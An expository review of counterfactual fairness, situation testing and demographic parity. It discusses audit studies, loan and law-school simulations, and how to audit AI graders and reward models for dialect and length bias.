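Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, reply that these critics overlook what a structural causal model does. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. That description fits the name swap but not abduction-action-prediction, which recomputes everything downstream of the attribute. Alvarez and Ruggieri side with Kohler-Hausmann against changing only the attribute. If a protected attribute is a social construct, they consider it clearly better to change its downstream effects too.

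This reply answers the complaint about holding traits fixed but not the third premise, because anyone who draws an arrow from race to dialect already treats them as two things. The reply also holds only if the causal model is right. Alvarez and Ruggieri say such a model has no ground truth, and they regard it as a record of what stakeholders and experts have agreed on, which may be mistaken. The reply leaves open Kasirzadeh and Smart's question of how anyone would know which traits do not depend on race.

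Silva (2024), one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, is more dismissive, calling the objection an "old favorite zombie" in a footnote to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. In Silva's summary, the critics observe that race has many aspects, doubt that any single intervention could control them all, and conclude that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. As summarized, the conclusion does not follow, because an auditor can change a name, and the name can affect the grade, whatever else race involves. But Kohler-Hausmann says explicitly that the objection is theoretical and does not concern practical manipulation, so Silva has refuted a weaker argument. Silva's paper is about another topic and does not pursue the matter, so the footnote is better read as a statement of position than as a full reply.

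Mossé and colleagues give the most complete answer. They imagine a bird that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can truthfully say that it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, but redness can still be a cause if colour and shade belong in two separate models, with a rule for which shades count as which colour. Race could likewise be a higher-level description of appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and so on. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these lower-level traits. We can accept the objection's second premise, because race and its constituents never appear as separate variables in the same model.

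Their solution requires what they call causal consistency, meaning that all lower-level changes that amount to the same higher-level change must have at least approximately the same effect on the outcome. The bird example meets this condition because changing crimson to cyan has the same effect as changing scarlet to turquoise. The essay judge fails it if a new name and a new dialect are each enough to make the essay read as a white student's, because one change lowers the score by two points and the other raises it by six. Race then has no single effect on this judge's scores, and an auditor would do better to report the two effects separately than to average them.

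The dispute affects how to describe the results of paired tests more than whether to run them. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that sending out matched résumés can produce evidence of discrimination. On this account, the evidence is convincing because most people believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race, not because the experiment has isolated race. Every party to the debate can accept the statement "The judge scored this essay two points lower under the name Greg," but Kohler-Hausmann would reject "Race changed the score by two points." The wording can have practical consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that if the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discriminatory treatment, studies that measure it could establish or discredit claims in court.

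### Which differences may a grader reward?

Suppose now that everyone agrees on the causal graph, in which the writer's group affects dialect and dialect affects the grade. The judge deducts six points for the dialect. Whether this is unfair depends on what the grade is for, as it did with formality in the letter-writing and van-driving jobs.

A judge that gives a maths proof 66 instead of 72 because it is written in African American Language is making an error, since the dialect doesn't affect the proof's validity. If the task is a test of formal writing and the students know this, some deduction seems defensible, because standard written English is part of what the teacher wants to measure. The two-point bonus for the name Jamal is wrong in both cases.

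Whether a grader should penalize length also depends on the purpose of the grade. If a user asks for a 100-word summary and gets 300 words, a reward model should deduct points. If the user asks for a full explanation of a theorem, the model should neither deduct nor add points for length itself. If writers from one group tend to write longer summaries, the deduction will lower that group's average score. Most people would probably accept this in a summary task, but they might not accept the same effect in a history exam, where the extra words do no harm.

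Even a legitimate path can have too large an effect. A teacher who accepts six points off for dialect in a writing test may well object to thirty. The judge might also score the argument lower because of the dialect. With separate scores for language and content, the auditor could allow dialect to affect the language score and require that the content score stay the same.

Silva says that the method does not decide which attributes to protect or what information a predictor may use. These are value judgements that no automated procedure should make. Path-specific methods also depend on such judgements, because somebody must deem certain paths fair, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes. People who agree on the graph can still disagree about which paths are fair. For example, a university may regard choice of department as the applicant's own affair, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann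 regard the pattern of men applying to mathematics as part of the problem that anti-discrimination laws exist to change.

An auditor who runs only a name swap is still choosing which effects of the attribute to accept. In the essay example, a test that accepted every effect of dialect would also change only the name, and would find the same two-point difference in Jamal's favour. An auditor who treats that result as the whole verdict accepts the dialect penalty, even without having considered it. It seems better to write down before the test which effects are acceptable for the task, and to ask people from the affected groups as well as the developers. Otherwise it is tempting to call a path legitimate after seeing how much of the difference passes through it.

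Another difficulty is that the attribute can affect the real outcome as well as the grade. In Silva's example, a counterfactually fair predictor would admit a university applicant from a disadvantaged group, but the applicant is still less likely to graduate because the disadvantage continues. Silva suggests that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making transfers to other programmes easy. Similarly, if an employer needs formal letters, raising an applicant's score from 66 to 70 does not make the applicant's next letter more formal. Training might, and an employer who thinks the penalty reflects unequal schooling could offer it.

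### Does the objection apply to length?

Much of the objection does not apply when the attribute belongs to a text, as length does. An editor can add 100 words to an answer without changing who wrote it, and nobody disputes what length is, because anyone can count the words. Length has no history of segregation, and the third premise, that the attribute consists partly of social practices and meanings, is false for it.

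A milder version of the problem remains with length, because making an answer longer means adding words, and words have content. Suppose an auditor lengthens an answer by 100 words in three different ways. Repeating a paragraph lowers the score by three points, adding a worked example raises it by four, and adding polite phrases leaves it unchanged. Causal consistency fails here too, since the reward model has no single response to length. The auditor can solve this by reporting which edit was made. A developer learns more from hearing that repetition lowers the score by three points than from a single figure for length, and needs no theory of society to interpret it.

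Dialect is an intermediate case. An auditor can rewrite a maths answer in standard English and compare the scores, and the result is as well defined as in a test of length. But recognising a difference in scores as racial discrimination requires knowing who speaks the dialect and how others have treated them for it. Kohler-Hausmann similarly argues that a police officer who disliked freckles would be acting on a personal whim, while one who disliked black people would be acting on a much larger system of meanings. A paired test could give identical results for a reward model that deducts six points from long answers and one that deducts six points from answers in African American Language. Both models misjudge quality, but only the second adds to a disadvantage that the writers already face elsewhere.

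## How does situation testing find individual cases?

Situation testing compares real people, so nobody has to work out what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to another group. It began as a legal tool that used live testers, and researchers later turned it into an algorithm that searches records of past decisions.

### Testers and résumés

In an audit study, researchers send two people with matched qualifications but from different groups to apply for the same job, and record who gets further. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes how researchers pair testers by height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and train them for several days to interview alike. Paired testers still differ in many ways. They also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally act in ways that confirm what they expect.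 Because testers are expensive, studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

In the experiment that Mossé and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan used invented résumés instead of live testers, which makes it a correspondence study. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers got four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé was randomly given an African-American-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The researchers took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised callbacks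 by nearly 30% for white-sounding names, but by less for African-American-sounding ones.

A paired test of a grader is a correspondence study with the grader in the employer's place, so the main objection to such studies is relevant here. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argued that audits depend on the unverified assumption that the qualities employers act on but researchers do not observe have the same distribution in both groups. If this assumption is false, an audit can find discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists.

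Neumark (2010) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that identical résumés do not remove the problem. Suppose two applicants from different groups both have résumés that show a quality of 60, and the job needs 70. The employer believes that the unseen part of quality has a standard deviation of 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The chance that the applicant is good enough is then about 16% in the first group and 2% in the second. If both résumés show a quality of 80, the chances are 84% and 98%. An employer with no dislike of either group would therefore favour the first group among weak applicants and the second among strong ones.

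A critic of the employer might say that this is no reason to distrust the résumé experiment altogether, since the employer in the example still treats identical applications differently because of a name.

Courts would probably agree. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, expect them to treat any use of the name as a pretext, even if the name only stands in for something like family background. The objection is therefore more about the size and cause of the effect than about whether names matter. Anyone who tests a grader can allow for it by using texts of several quality levels, since a bias may change direction between weak and strong texts.

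### Which employers discriminate?

A regulator can't tell from an average gap in callbacks which employers to investigate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data the gap averaged 3.1 percentage points, but most employers hardly discriminated while a few discriminated heavily. Kline and Walters estimate that the gap's standard deviation across jobs was 8.2 points.

To find those few, Kline and Walters assume that each employer has a fixed probability of calling back applicants with white-sounding names and a fixed probability for those with black-sounding names. They define discrimination as a difference between the two probabilities. Suppose an employer gets two applications of each kind and calls back only the two with white-sounding names. A fair employer who calls back two of the four will do this by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two applicants out of four.

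Evidence from other employers helps show whether the pattern reflects discrimination or chance. Suppose 60 employers each call back exactly two applicants, and 24 of them pick both white-sounding names. If all 60 were fair, about 10 would make that choice by chance. So at least 14 of the 24, or 58%, are probably discriminating, although nobody can tell which. Kline and Walters tighten such bounds by using all the callback patterns together. In a later experiment with 2,305 jobs for new graduates, they estimate that at least 85% of the employers with this pattern were discriminating.

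However, few discriminating employers show such a clear pattern. Kline and Walters calculate that, with ten applications to each employer, a regulator could detect only 7 to 10% of the discriminating employers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the fair ones.

An auditor who can run a learned grader can have it score thousands of pairs, but an outside auditor may have only a record of past decisions and no way to submit new applications.

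### Searching past decisions

*k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention* (Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) describes an algorithm that searches such a record for people who resemble the complainant, the person whose treatment is in question. Suppose the complainant is a woman whose loan application a bank rejected. The algorithm has five steps.

1. **Distance.** For a numerical attribute, such as salary, take the difference between two people and divide it by the attribute's range. For a category, such as occupation, count 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The distance between two people is the average over all attributes except the protected one.
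2. **Control group.** Find the k women nearest to the complainant.
3. **Test group.** Find the k men nearest to her.
4. **Difference in rejection rates.** Subtract the share of rejections in the test group, p_t, from the share in the control group, p_c:

Δp = p_c − p_t

5. **Confidence interval.** Calculate a lower limit for the difference:

Δp − z · √( ( p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t) ) / k )

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The case is statistically significant if this limit is above the difference that the auditor is willing to tolerate, usually zero.

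If the bank rejected 9 of the 15 nearest women and 2 of the 15 nearest men, the difference in rejection rates (Δp) is 0.47 and its lower limit is about 0.21, so the case is significant.

With groups this small, the interval makes differences count as significant too easily. Three rejections among the women and none among the men give a lower limit of 0.03, which counts as significant. But if three rejections fell at random on 30 people, all three would be among the 15 women about 11% of the time. If the bank rejected all 15 women and no men, the formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Exact methods for small samples avoid these problems. Running many tests also produces false alarms, and an auditor who tests 1,700 women at the 5% level could get about 85 of them.

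Thanh and colleagues also train a classifier on the flagged cases to describe which kinds of applicant face discrimination, and they change the decisions in those records before anyone trains a new model on the data. A developer could in principle do the same with the preference labels used to train a reward model.

### Moving the centre of the test group

Matching a woman to men by salary amounts to an attribute-only change, so it is a questionable way to find comparable men if women earn less because of past discrimination. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a causal graph to guide the search for similar people. Alvarez and Ruggieri go further with counterfactual situation testing, which they introduced in 2023 and extended in 2025. They compute the complainant's counterfactual by abduction, action and prediction, then fill the test group with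 the men nearest to that counterfactual instead of the men nearest to her. The distance measure, the control group and the calculation stay the same.

In one example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and less than $8,000 in her account applies for a loan. Her counterfactual as a man has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who earn about $35,000, while counterfactual situation testing would compare her with men who earn about $51,000.

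Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. In the equations behind the data, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average. It lowers the account balance by $1,200 directly and by another $4,500 through salary. The bank does not use gender. It approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance > 225,000.

An average woman therefore loses 15,000 + 5 × 5,700 = 43,500 points, and women who miss the threshold by less than that would typically get the loan if they were men. The woman in the example would not, because she scores about 75,000 at most and her counterfactual scores about 120,000, which is still below the threshold.

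The table shows how many cases each test found with 15 neighbours per group, including in the law-school data. The number of statistically significant cases is in brackets. The "centres" are the complainant and her counterfactual. The auditor can leave them out or count each as the sixteenth member of its own group.

| Test | Loans: women | Law school: non-white applicants | Law school: women |
|---|---|---|---|
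| Situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, without centres | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| Counterfactual fairness alone | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with centres | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |

Comparing each woman with men near her counterfactual raised the number of loan cases found from 55 to 288, including all of the original 55. In the cases that only the counterfactual version found, the bank had rejected 92% of the women in the control groups. It had also rejected 99% of the men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing did not flag these cases. The bank had rejected only 5% of the men near the women's counterfactuals.

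The 55 cases are doubtful. The bank treats a man and a woman with the same salary and balance identically, so perfect matching would have found no cases. Judging by the average salaries and balances, the women in these control groups scored about 224,800 and the men in the test groups about 227,900, just on either side of the threshold. Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran the test in the opposite direction, looking for women whom the bank had favoured, and ordinary situation testing flagged 45. They take this as a reason to question the ordinary comparison in a setting known to be biased against women. Imperfect matching is a simpler explanation, since it would produce similar numbers of false alarms in both directions. Requiring statistical significance removed few of these cases, since 44 of the 55 and 41 of the 45 passed.

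### What the extra cases are

Counterfactual fairness compares only the two centres, the woman and her counterfactual. Alvarez and Ruggieri count a case when the bank rejects the woman but would accept her counterfactual, and they found 376 such cases. Counterfactual situation testing with the centres included found all of these and 44 more.

Many of the 420 cases appear only when the centres are included. For one complainant, the bank rejected all 16 members of the control group and 15 of the 16 in the test group. The one man it accepted was her counterfactual. The difference in rejection rates is 1/16, or about 0.06, and it disappears if the centres are left out. The versions with and without the centres found the same 272 significant cases.

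The 44 additional women passed the counterfactual fairness test but failed the neighbourhood test. Alvarez and Ruggieri show how this can happen with a woman whom the bank would reject whether she were female or male. If her male counterfactual falls just short of the threshold, most of the men near it may be above the threshold, while all the women near her are below.

In the loan data, the opposite happened. The bank accepted every man in the test groups of these 44 women, including the women's counterfactuals. Since the women passed counterfactual fairness, the bank must have accepted them too. Suppose a woman scores 228,000 and gets her loan. Five of the women near her might fall below 225,000 and be rejected, while her counterfactual scores about 271,500 and everyone near it gets a loan. The test then compares 5 rejections out of 16 with none and reports discrimination. That is a reasonable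 finding about women with finances like hers, but the bank did not reject her.

A method that flags more cases is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations that generated the data, so the 376 cases should be close to the true set of women who lost a loan because of their gender. Without the centres, counterfactual situation testing missed at least 88 of them, and ordinary situation testing missed at least 321. With the centres, counterfactual situation testing found all 376 but also flagged 44 women who had got their loans. Neighbours seem more useful when a decision is partly random or the counterfactual is only a rough estimate, because a single comparison could then easily mislead. They also show whether a complaint fits a wider pattern, which courts ask about.

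The method added a list of individual cases, but it wasn't needed to show that the bank's decisions were skewed. The bank accepted 39.1% of women and 60.8% of men, so a group comparison would have shown the gap. The 2025 paper gives 13.5% and 40%, but these are accepted women and accepted men as shares of all applicants.

The length of that list depends on k. With 250 neighbours per group instead of 15, the version without centres flagged 534 women. A larger k also makes the test less individual and more like a group comparison. If the groups included all the women and all the men, Δp would equal the overall gap for everyone, and every woman would count as a case.

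Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that looking for indirect discrimination in data known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". A flagged case is only initial evidence, and the bank could still argue that it needs to consider income.

### Law-school applicants

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on data from real people, using the law-school survey and causal model from Kusner and colleagues' experiment, but they invented the admission decisions. Applicants got in if 0.6 times their grade-point average plus 0.4 times their LSAT score exceeded 20.8, a threshold based on the typical entry requirements of Yale's law school. Grade-point averages only go up to 4 and LSAT scores go up to 48, so the rule depends almost entirely on the LSAT. It admitted 505 people. The admission rate was 2.58% for white applicants and 0.94% for non-white applicants, and 2.65% for men and 1.88% for women.

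For race, the results resemble those for loans: moving the centre raised the count from 33 to 256. For sex, the count rose only from 77 to 78, and the number of significant cases fell from 57 to 43. This fits Kusner and colleagues' finding that changing a student's sex hardly changed the predictions. If an attribute has little influence on the inputs, the counterfactual stays close to the complainant, and the two methods pick nearly the same test group.

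Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested for discrimination against non-white women, who made up 8.4% of the applicants. European Union law recognises multiple discrimination, which a complainant must show separately for each attribute, but not intersectional discrimination, which concerns the combination of attributes. Without the centres, the method found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri see this as evidence that the law should treat the two separately.

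Race seems to account for most of the difference. In the cases that only the intersectional test found, the average rejection rates in the control and test groups were 96% and 94% in the test for sex, 93% and 23% in the test for race, and 93% and 1% in the test for the combination. Most of these women had a strong claim about race and a weak one about sex, so they failed a test that required both. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that this is why lawyers advise complainants to focus on the dominant attribute.

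### Neighbourhoods of graded texts

Applying the method to a grader would require a record of graded texts, each writer's group, and enough similar texts from both groups. For a reward model, the texts compared should also be responses to the same prompt, because scores under different prompts may not be on the same scale. As with individual fairness, the hardest requirement is a measure of distance between texts that people on both sides of a complaint would accept.

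The choice of distance can decide the result. The judge gave Jamal's essay 66, and the pass mark was 68. If the distance includes dialect, his nearest neighbours among white students wrote equally good essays in the same dialect. They score 64 and fail as he does, so Δp is 0. If the distance covers only the quality of the content, his nearest white neighbours probably wrote in standard English. They score 70 and pass, so Δp is 1. Leaving dialect out of the distance has much the same effect as moving the centre to a counterfactual essay, and it requires the same judgement about whether dialect should count.

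Language models can turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the distance between two embeddings is easy to compute. But this distance probably reflects dialect as well as content, so it would not settle which essays count as similar. The grader's own internal representation would be a particularly bad choice because texts that it represents as similar tend to get similar scores. A grader that scored dialect as poor reasoning would therefore appear to treat similar essays alike.

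Another option is to learn the distance from data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns how much weight each attribute should get. But weights learned from biased grades could build that bias into the test.

It seems safer to have people check the distance measure. Teachers who do not know the writers' groups could read pairs of essays that are a small distance apart and say whether they deserve the same grade. The auditor should also set a maximum distance and report how many essays have too few neighbours within it, because an essay's fifteenth-nearest neighbour may not be similar to it. Running the test in both directions, as Alvarez and Ruggieri did with the loans, would give a rough idea of how many cases come from poor matching.

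## When do equal group averages hide unfair grades?

The bank in the simulated loan data accepted a much smaller share of women than of men. That gap alone shows that the bank was not counterfactually fair, because counterfactual fairness implies equal acceptance rates unless something confounds the attribute. Confounding means the attribute is associated with the decision for some reason other than its own effects, such as a common cause. Counterfactuals can therefore help detect unfairness only where group averages agree or are misleading because of confounding.

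### From fair grades to equal averages

Write Ŷ_a for the decision a person would receive if their attribute were a. The proof takes four steps.

1. Under counterfactual fairness, Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a′ have the same distribution among people with attribute a and features x. Averaging over x gives P(Ŷ_a′ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a = 1 | A = a).
2. People with attribute a actually received Ŷ_a, so the right-hand side is their observed pass rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
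3. If nothing confounds the attribute, people with attribute a would have fared under a′ just as people with attribute a′ do. The left-hand side is therefore P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′).
4. The two observed pass rates are equal, which is demographic parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, give a version of this proof and point out that a predictor can therefore be tested simply, because one that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair. They rebuilt the predictors from the law-school experiment and compared predictions across four groups defined by race and sex. Fair K's predictions did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.95), but Fair Add's did (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). This suggests that Fair Add's causal model is wrong for these students, or that something confounds race or sex in the data.

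The third step is the weak point. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider it reasonable to assume no confounding, since the other variables in a model do not usually cause a person's race or gender. But the way people get into a dataset can have the same effect as a common cause. Suppose a grader scores cover letters only by quality, group membership does not affect quality, and only the best writers of one group apply. That group will have a higher average score, although the grader is counterfactually fair. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, prove more generally that truly counterfactually fair predictors are certain to satisfy parity only if, among the people in the data, the attribute is independent of the values their features would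 take under each attribute.

### Penalties that cancel

Suppose half of one group's texts are maths answers and half are personal advice, and a reward model scores the maths answers 2 points too low and the advice 2 points too high. These errors cancel out, so the group's average is correct even though every score is wrong. If the pass mark is 65, a maths answer that deserves 66 gets 64 and fails, while a piece of advice that deserves 64 gets 66 and passes.

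Comparing averages separately for each task reveals both errors, but the auditor has to think of the right split. Task is an obvious one to try for dialect, since a model's preference may reverse between tasks, but the reversal could also depend on tone or question difficulty. Trying many splits also leaves fewer texts in each and produces more false alarms.

Researchers who infer causes from statistical patterns usually assume that opposing effects do not cancel exactly, since that would be a coincidence. This assumption, called faithfulness, seems less safe for errors in graders. An auditor with a few hundred texts cannot distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of 0.1, so approximate cancellation is enough to hide a problem. Developers also sometimes adjust a model until the group averages match, which may only balance one error against another. Silva describes such a predictor, in which the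 analyst uses the attribute's direct effect on the prediction to offset its effect through other features.

### Better texts that offset a penalty

Confounding can hide a penalty too. Suppose one group's letters have an average quality of 74, because only its better writers apply, while everyone else's average 70. If the grader deducts 4 points from each of the first group's letters, both groups get an average score of 70. Comparing letters of equal quality would reveal the deduction, unless the measure of quality comes from annotators who make the same deduction.

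Matching on the wrong variable can also mislead, and the Berkeley admissions data are the classic case. Chiappa and Gillam's test covered only the six largest departments. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that in 1973 the university decided on 12,763 applicants to 101 departments and admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the data in 1975, found no significant difference between the sexes within departments, and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

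If nothing confounds sex, the overall gap refutes counterfactual fairness in its original form, because the women's choice of more competitive departments counts as an effect of sex. Bickel's comparison within departments addresses the narrower question of whether the committees treated men and women differently. The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison can go wrong if something unobserved affects both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another.

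Suppose that half the men who apply to a department have strong technical skills, but all the women do, because women with weaker skills apply elsewhere. The committee admits 80% of strong men and 40% of weak men, or 60% of men overall. If it also admits 60% of the women, the overall rates match, but a strong woman's chance is 20 percentage points lower than a strong man's.

Bhadane and colleagues allow for hidden factors of this kind and work out what the data can still rule out. Take one department, and consider people who would apply there and get in if they were men. Then consider people who would apply there and be turned down if they were women. If the committee ignores sex, nobody can belong to both sets, so their shares of the population cannot add up to more than 1. As long as nothing confounds sex, both shares can be read off the data:

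P(applies to d and gets in | man) + P(applies to d and is rejected | woman) ≤ 1

The same must hold for every department and with the sexes swapped. These conditions are a case of Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. A violation would show that sex affected admission directly.

To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of underlying rates that were plausible given the data on the six largest departments. None violated the inequalities. They also proved that any data satisfying the inequalities could have arisen without a direct effect of sex. Because such data could also have arisen with one, they call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable", a more cautious verdict than Bickel's team reached.

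The test had little chance of finding unfairness, because even a department that admitted every man and rejected every woman would have passed. A department can violate the inequality only if its share of all male applicants plus its share of all female applicants exceeds 100%, and none of the six departments attracted as much as a third of either sex.

The inequalities matter mainly to auditors who cannot run a name swap. Similar reasoning gives bounds on the size of the effect.

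### Equal pass rates, different people

Silva gives an example in which no split of the data helps. Each person has a feature X, which would take the value X₀ if they belonged to group 0 and X₁ if they belonged to group 1. The two values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The grader standardises within each group,

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the person's group. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so parity holds. If we add a pass mark of 0, half of each group passes.

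The share of people who would pass in one group but fail in the other is arccos(ρ)/π. To see why, we can picture each person as an arrow pointing in a random direction from the centre of a circle. The person's two scores are the arrow's projections onto two axes set at an angle of arccos(ρ). The scores have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, which together take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

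| Correlation ρ | Share of people whose decision would change | Chance that someone who scores 1 would also pass in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The observed data are the same in every row, because each person belongs to one group and gets one score. Even randomly assigning people to groups would leave ρ unknown. The cover-letter example avoided the problem by keeping the author's background term at U = 5 in both worlds, which assumes that ρ is 1. Redrawing part of the author's luck, as Generali Lince and colleagues do, means assuming a lower ρ.

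Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, sort people facing a pass-or-fail decision into four types: those who would pass in either group, those who would fail in either, those who would pass only in group 0, and those who would pass only in group 1. If half of each group passes, the share of people who would get the same decision in either group could be anything from 0 to 1. They prove that no set of independence conditions, such as parity or equalized odds, limits this share.

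When one outcome is rare, the pass rates limit how many people's decisions could change with their group. If a safety classifier blocks 2% of each group, at most 4% of people would have received a different decision in the other group. But that 4% could include everyone the classifier blocked.

Bhadane and colleagues construct an admissions rule that is as unfair as possible in this sense. For each applicant, something like a hidden coin toss determines whether the department would admit them only if they were male or only if they were female. Every department admits half of the men and half of the women, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex alone had been different. If a grader followed such a rule, with some feature of the text in place of the coin, a paired test would detect it immediately, because the decision would change in every pair.

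An auditor can run a grader on both versions of a text, so if only the attribute differs between them, the auditor can measure the correlation between the two grades. This isn't possible if changing the attribute would also have changed how the person wrote, because the auditor doesn't have the text that person would have written.

### Are the two criteria basically the same?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are "basically equivalent". Silva replies that neither implies the other in general. They largely agree that counterfactual fairness implies parity in simple cases without confounding, though Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to parity. They mainly disagree about whether parity implies counterfactual fairness.

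For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They define a background variable u as that predictor's output and a new predictor that returns u, so the two predictors give the same predictions. Parity makes u independent of the protected attribute, as they require of a background variable. Changing the attribute while holding u fixed does not change the new predictor's output, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

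The argument is wrong to treat the standardised score u as a background variable. Background variables are supposed to describe what stays the same about a person when the attribute changes, but a standardised score can change. In Silva's example, a person who scores 1 in one group might score −0.3 in the other, and whether this can happen depends on ρ. The construction in effect assumes that ρ is 1. Silva describes the error as treating a mathematical construct as though it were a real cause.

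Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge part of this. They say that they start with only a predictor and can choose the causal model, and they cite an earlier result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model. Read this way, their theorem is correct but shows only that every predictor with equal pass rates is fair under some causal model. That includes the earlier classifier that passed random prompts from one group. An auditor needs to know whether the predictor is fair under the true causal model.

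Silva also describes a case where parity does imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose that X = A + ε, where ε is normally distributed and a person's ε would stay the same if their attribute A were different. A linear predictor built from A and X can then satisfy parity only by depending on ε alone, which makes it counterfactually fair. This conclusion requires a single ε shared across all values of A. If each value had its own ε, no experiment could distinguish this from the shared case, but the predictor could be unfair.

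In Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, two simple methods that adjust scores to the same distribution in each group satisfied parity on the law-school data, with slightly lower errors (0.919 and 0.921) than Fair K (0.936). They suggest that a simpler method may be as good if nobody can check a causal model. But the methods ranked individuals very differently, which surprised Rosenblatt and Witter because the predictors were fair by the same definitions. The table above suggests that such disagreement is unsurprising, since parity does not determine which individuals pass. Silva adds that the law-school data contain a lot of noise, so unstable rankings are to be expected anyway.

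### Choosing the right group comparison

Parity is not always the right condition to check. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing an attribute of the text never changes the prediction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets the same requirement for reward models. Invariance can't be checked directly with ordinary data, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy and that can be tested on such data. Which condition applies depends on how the labels arose.

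- **The text affects the label.** Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it. If the attribute and the label have a common cause, such as the type of product, and nobody selected the data by attribute and label, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of the attribute. This is demographic parity.
- **The label affects the text.** A film reviewer settles on a number of stars and then writes a review to match. An invariant predictor's scores must then be independent of the attribute among texts with the same label, which is equalized odds.
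- **Selection links the attribute and the label.** Suppose that the text affects the label, but the dataset includes only certain combinations of attribute and label. If the part of the text that the attribute does not influence contains everything relevant to the label, equalized odds is again the right condition.

Preference labels mostly belong to the first case, because annotators read the responses before choosing. Selection may also matter if a developer then filters the data, for example by discarding pairs on which annotators disagreed.

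Anthis and Veitch show what happens when an auditor checks the wrong condition. They added an invented protected attribute to census data on income and biased the data in three ways. For each kind of bias, they built a counterfactually fair predictor and measured the gaps between groups in parity, equalized odds and calibration. Calibration requires that people who receive the same prediction are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group.

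| Source of bias in the data | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects errors in the label | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection by attribute and label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection by attribute and other features | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

All three predictors are fair, but each fails two of the three tests. An auditor who tested all three for parity would wrongly call two of them unfair.

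Anthis and Veitch go further and prove that the matching condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in each of these situations. Their proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out cancellation and Silva's example. Fawkes and Evans reach almost the opposite conclusion. They show that only a vanishingly small share of the discrete-variable causal models that satisfy the independence conditions are counterfactually invariant.

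Both results are correct, and both depend on which models one considers typical. In a model that nobody had adjusted, exact independence would be an unlikely coincidence if there were an effect, so the natural explanation is that there is none. Fawkes and Evans take the independence as given and count all the ways it could arise. Their view seems more appropriate for a grader trained to have equal group averages, because the training explains the independence.

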